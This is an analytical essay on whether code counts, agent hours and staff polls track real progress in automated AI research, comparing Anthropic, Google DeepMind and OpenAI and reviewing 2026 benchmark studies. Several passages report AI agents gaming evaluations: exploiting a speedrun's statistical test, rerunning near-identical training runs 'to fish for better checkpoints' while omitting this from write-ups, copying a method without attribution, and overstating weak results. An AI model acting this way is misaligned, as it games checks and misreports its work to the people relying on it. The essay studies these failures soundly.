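| 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 7.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.92 | 17 |

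Unless the elasticity is zero, its value makes only a modest difference at today's estimated uplift. It makes an enormous difference to forecasts of what happens when AI does nearly all the work. We will therefore learn little from current measurements about which forecast is right, since a speed of 1.55 is hard to distinguish from 1.92.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same compute as today's AI companies but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a large, fast automated workforce to make much more.

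The argument is a good reason to doubt that labour hardly matters, but adding labour can speed research up less than removing it slows research down. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a quarter makes research 2.65 times slower, while quadrupling it makes research only 1.7 times faster. Someone could therefore agree that the slow company would do badly and still expect a limited supply of chips to hold back the fast one.

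Experiments would provide better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends them because existing data on both the inputs and outputs of AI research is weak. For example, figures on a company's own staff and compute leave out the outside research it benefits from. A company could give some randomly chosen teams more chips and others more people, then compare the teams' findings.

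A test can also hold compute fixed and vary the researcher. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI researcher 40 hours on a single chip to get the best score it can on a task. The researcher chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Fast coding can't make up for badly chosen experiments, because those experiments use up part of the 40 hours. The test measures judgement far more directly than a count of experiments does, although 40 chip-hours is tiny compared with what a large company uses.

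### Agents as part of the input

Output per person also becomes harder to interpret when people no longer do all the work. Suppose ten researchers produce 20 findings a year. The company then adds agents that produce ten more findings of the same quality on their own. Findings per researcher rise from two to three, although the researchers are no more productive. If the company then dismisses five researchers and the rest work as before, the total falls back to 20 findings, but findings per researcher rise to four, twice the original figure.

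Software companies face this problem too, but in research the agents also compete with experiments for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments. If a company moves a fifth of its experimental compute to agents, Greenblatt's rule implies that research slows by about 10 per cent unless the agents help. Researcher uplift has to rise by 20 per cent to offset this. A report that gave only the number of staff and the total number of chips would show no change in inputs.

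When agents run overlapping experiments, knowledge also grows more slowly than agent hours. Greenblatt similarly thinks a company whose staff work four times as fast is much better off than one with four times as many staff. Adding agents is often more like hiring staff than speeding them up, so a company can't use the growth in agent hours as the uplift in Greenblatt's formula.

Outsiders would need to know how the inputs have changed to interpret any figure for output per researcher. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties could start estimating headcount and compute use from public sources.

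### Measuring the same outcome again

Some machine learning research results are easy to measure repeatedly, which is a big advantage over ordinary software. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and researchers can calculate it on text the model hasn't seen. They can train a small model with and without a change, then compare the losses, or see how much less compute the new version needs to reach the old loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods reduced the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Software teams have similar measures for narrow qualities such as running time, but not for how useful a payroll program is.

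The speedrun shows how precise such a measure can be. Agents had to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, starting from a version that needed 3,290. The best human claim was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times on fixed seeds and beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand attempts. It could not improve its score by padding its code or writing a flattering report. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which is 81.7 per cent of the way from the starting version to the human record.

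These measures still have serious limits. Prime Intellect cautions that methods from a speedrun may not work for large models, and in its earlier runs, agents exploited the statistical test by choosing how many runs to include. A low loss or a high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even an accurate measure of progress doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities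 progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so the faster rise may not have come from AI doing research.

### Good engineering, rejected research

Fable 5 did much worse when the target was a new method. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether AI models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique called SDPO (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Standard methods give a model a single score for each attempt at a problem, whereas SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

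Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's would have achieved 35 per cent on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and more than half of the apparent gain disappeared when Epoch compared the techniques after similar training times. In their summary of the test, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

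Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Even when a technique is useless, the best of ten runs will typically beat its average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Fable 5 described its reruns in its private reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. An activity measure would have counted every rerun as an experiment.

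Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. It still didn't match the original, so both finding a good idea and implementing it were difficult. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect models to keep improving quickly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and gave agents questions with no fixed score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles what it has seen before. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running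 the model and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would any other submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing, although 9 of 11 collaborators on the study had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. They also left a script that reproduced every result. A software manager looking at the logs would have judged both projects productive.

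The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They then presented weak negative results as important findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent used half its budget for running the model, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

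Both authors found minor results in the work that interested them. Two papers are a very small sample, but Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the agents' own final reviews didn't recommend acceptance either.

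How much these results matter for AI companies depends on what kind of research they mostly do. Much of it may resemble the speedrun, where researchers have a clear score and can combine known ideas until it improves. Engineering output would then be a reasonable guide to progress, though it would overstate it. If the largest gains come from new ideas like SDPO, a company could do many times as much engineering without finding such ideas any faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the balance between the two. The companies could find out by tracing the improvements in their latest models back to the people or agents who came up with them. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced.

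## At AI companies, do code counts and progress measures agree?

We can test AI companies' activity figures only roughly until the companies trace their advances to whoever made them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish some figures on code, agent time or experiments, and have commented on how fast their research as a whole is moving. If the activity figures are a good guide to research speed, a company's models should improve faster when its figures rise severalfold.

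### Anthropic before November

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold researcher uplift. In April, the company judged that its overall acceleration was well short of twofold. Both can be true, since Greenblatt's rough rule, with its central exponents, converts a fourfold uplift into progress only 1.76 times as fast. But 1.76 is still fairly close to two, so either the staff overestimated their uplift or labour matters less than the rule assumes. Greenblatt doubted the staff estimate, writing in the Redwood Research post that Claude was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having all its employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

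We can convert merged code the same way, using Kwa's formula to get from code to uplift and Greenblatt's rule to get from uplift to progress.

| Quarter | Merged code per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied researcher uplift | Implied rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

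By this conversion, an eightfold rise in code is compatible with progress only about 50 per cent faster, even before any correction for padding.

Anthropic's public position in August was consistent with that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's merged production code and that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

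The private version of the same risk report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling, even though no existing measure of progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

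The published estimates kept rising during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and a later estimate of about 1.7 from its documentation for a Haiku model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR access to internal records and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and used the company's scores for them.

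Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thinks most of them fit about equally well.

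The range is so wide partly because an index has no natural unit. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. Annual progress seems to have doubled, from 10 points to 20. But the distance between scores depends on an assumption about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones. If a different assumption puts the third model at 122, annual progress rose by only 20 per cent, even though the tasks each model solved have not changed. METR's estimate is sensitive to this kind of assumption.

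The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its own trend may be the better guide. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later recovery look like acceleration.

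METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include unreleased models. Scores kept rising at the faster rate with the newer internal models, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

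*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The conversion from merged code fits this account, since it implies only a 20 per cent gain in the last quarter of 2025, when the index was already speeding up.

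The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would still be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier rate. AI therefore multiplies the rate by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.1 if it is three times as fast. The baseline years included some help from AI, so the factor relative to no AI at all is somewhat higher.

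This matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling relative to the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold if that rate is the old trend, but 1.67 falls short if the rate includes the gains from hiring. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later it declared the threshold met.

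By October, staff estimates were much further from the index than the code count was. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold uplift would make progress 2.9 times as fast, while an AI factor of 1.67 requires an uplift of about 3.5. The code count from the second quarter implies an uplift of 2.8, and engineers have probably merged more code per person since then.

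Cotra reconciles the poll with the index differently. For better methods alone to double Anthropic's progress, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding them and compute stays the same, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the poll's 12. But METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and Greenblatt's rule and Cotra's calculation are both plausible, so the match doesn't confirm either the poll or the calculation.

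Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see what is missing. The public index figures alone support a weaker conclusion than METR's, because some analyses put the acceleration at only 1.1.

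### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October. The report also found that some components of the research had been automated, with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

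The comparison between Google and Anthropic is the clearest case of a code measure and a progress measure diverging. In the spring, Google's reported share of AI-generated code was not far below Anthropic's. If that share determined the speed of research, the two companies should have accelerated by similar amounts.

The 88 per cent figure doesn't explain the difference by itself, because an engineer who types one sentence of instructions and one who writes half the code both count as contributing to a change. People could be involved in 88 per cent of changes and save most of their time, or almost none of it.

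A steadily rising index is also compatible with some acceleration, because small changes in a trend are hard to detect. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year and the rate doubles. After two months, the newest model is 2.3 points above the old trend, a difference small enough to fit within that interval. After six months, it is 7 points above, which is easier to detect. The company may also have needed AI's help to keep progress steady, if good ideas were getting harder to find.

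By November 29 the company was describing its progress differently. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs without people, and that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

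Research could have sped up after the October report, but seven weeks is too short for an index to show it. More likely, the two statements use different standards, since AI can be a major factor in designing and debugging new models without making the whole process significantly faster than its old trend. The four releases don't show whether research sped up either. The models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several variants of one advance, much as a software team can split one deployment into five.

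### OpenAI's activity figures

OpenAI published more about activity than about progress in September. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* contrasts OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday with the lack of any evidence that research output had risen to match. How much research labour the agents add depends on what an agent's workday is worth relative to a researcher's, which could be almost anything. They add 31 per cent to OpenAI's research labour if it is worth a tenth as much, and 155 per cent if it is worth half as much.

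The number of experiments is closer to research output than code counts are. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that the increase was correlated with use of Codex. But the supply of compute also rose substantially, which could have raised the number of experiments without help from agents. The correlation with Codex doesn't rule this out, since people who run many experiments have more reason to use a coding agent.

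OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that the company's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, agents clearly succeeded at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly failed at 20 and had uncertain outcomes on the other 40, the chart would show a success rate of 67 per cent, but the true rate could be between 40 and 80 per cent.

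The September disclosure gives no figure for overall progress. OpenAI said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its activity figures. In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI added its own version of the Epoch index to the outputs it tracks, which include lines of code and experiments. The index allows a comparison of activity with progress at OpenAI, but the company would still have to separate the effect of agents from that of compute.

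The same update shows how much the choice of task matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

### Three companies side by side

The table pairs each company's activity or survey figures with the nearest statement about its progress as a whole.

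| Company and date (2026) | Activity or survey figure | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March–April | Fourfold uplift in staff poll; 5.8 times as much merged code | Well short of twofold |
| Anthropic, June–August | Eight times as much merged code | Not yet twofold in public; just under two in private |
| Anthropic, October | Staff 12 times faster in Slack polls | About twofold according to METR, perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI |
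| Google DeepMind, October | AI writes most production code; 88% of changes need a person | No significant acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, November | Four models in five weeks | Self-improvement a major factor; no figure given |
| OpenAI, August–September | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; record experiments per experimenter | "Meaningfully accelerating"; no figure given |

At Anthropic, the amount of code, staff estimates and estimated progress all rose during 2026, but code rose about eightfold and progress about twofold. Anyone who took the eightfold figure in June as a measure of research speed would have overestimated the speedup by a factor of about four. Ignoring the figure would also have been a mistake, since Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

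The agreement in direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything that grows during a year will rise together with code, probably including Anthropic's headcount and revenue. METR's estimate of AI's share also isn't fully independent of the company polls it is supposed to help check, because it draws on interviews with staff at the same company.

Lags make the pairs harder to interpret. Code merged in June may help to produce a model that employees first use in October, so METR's assessment probably reflects little of September's surge in merged changes. If that code is useful, the index should rise even faster in early 2027. If the index keeps rising at its current pace, either much of the new code had little value or something else, such as the supply of chips, is slowing research. Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run will complicate this test, because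 a later model would make progress look slower however useful the code was.

We can learn even less by comparing companies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use their own index and baseline, and METR's analysis of Anthropic shows that such choices can move an estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, so the two companies' speedups could be more similar than their statements suggest. Even if all three companies published comparable figures for both activity and progress, two unrelated measures would still rank them in the same order one time in six by chance.
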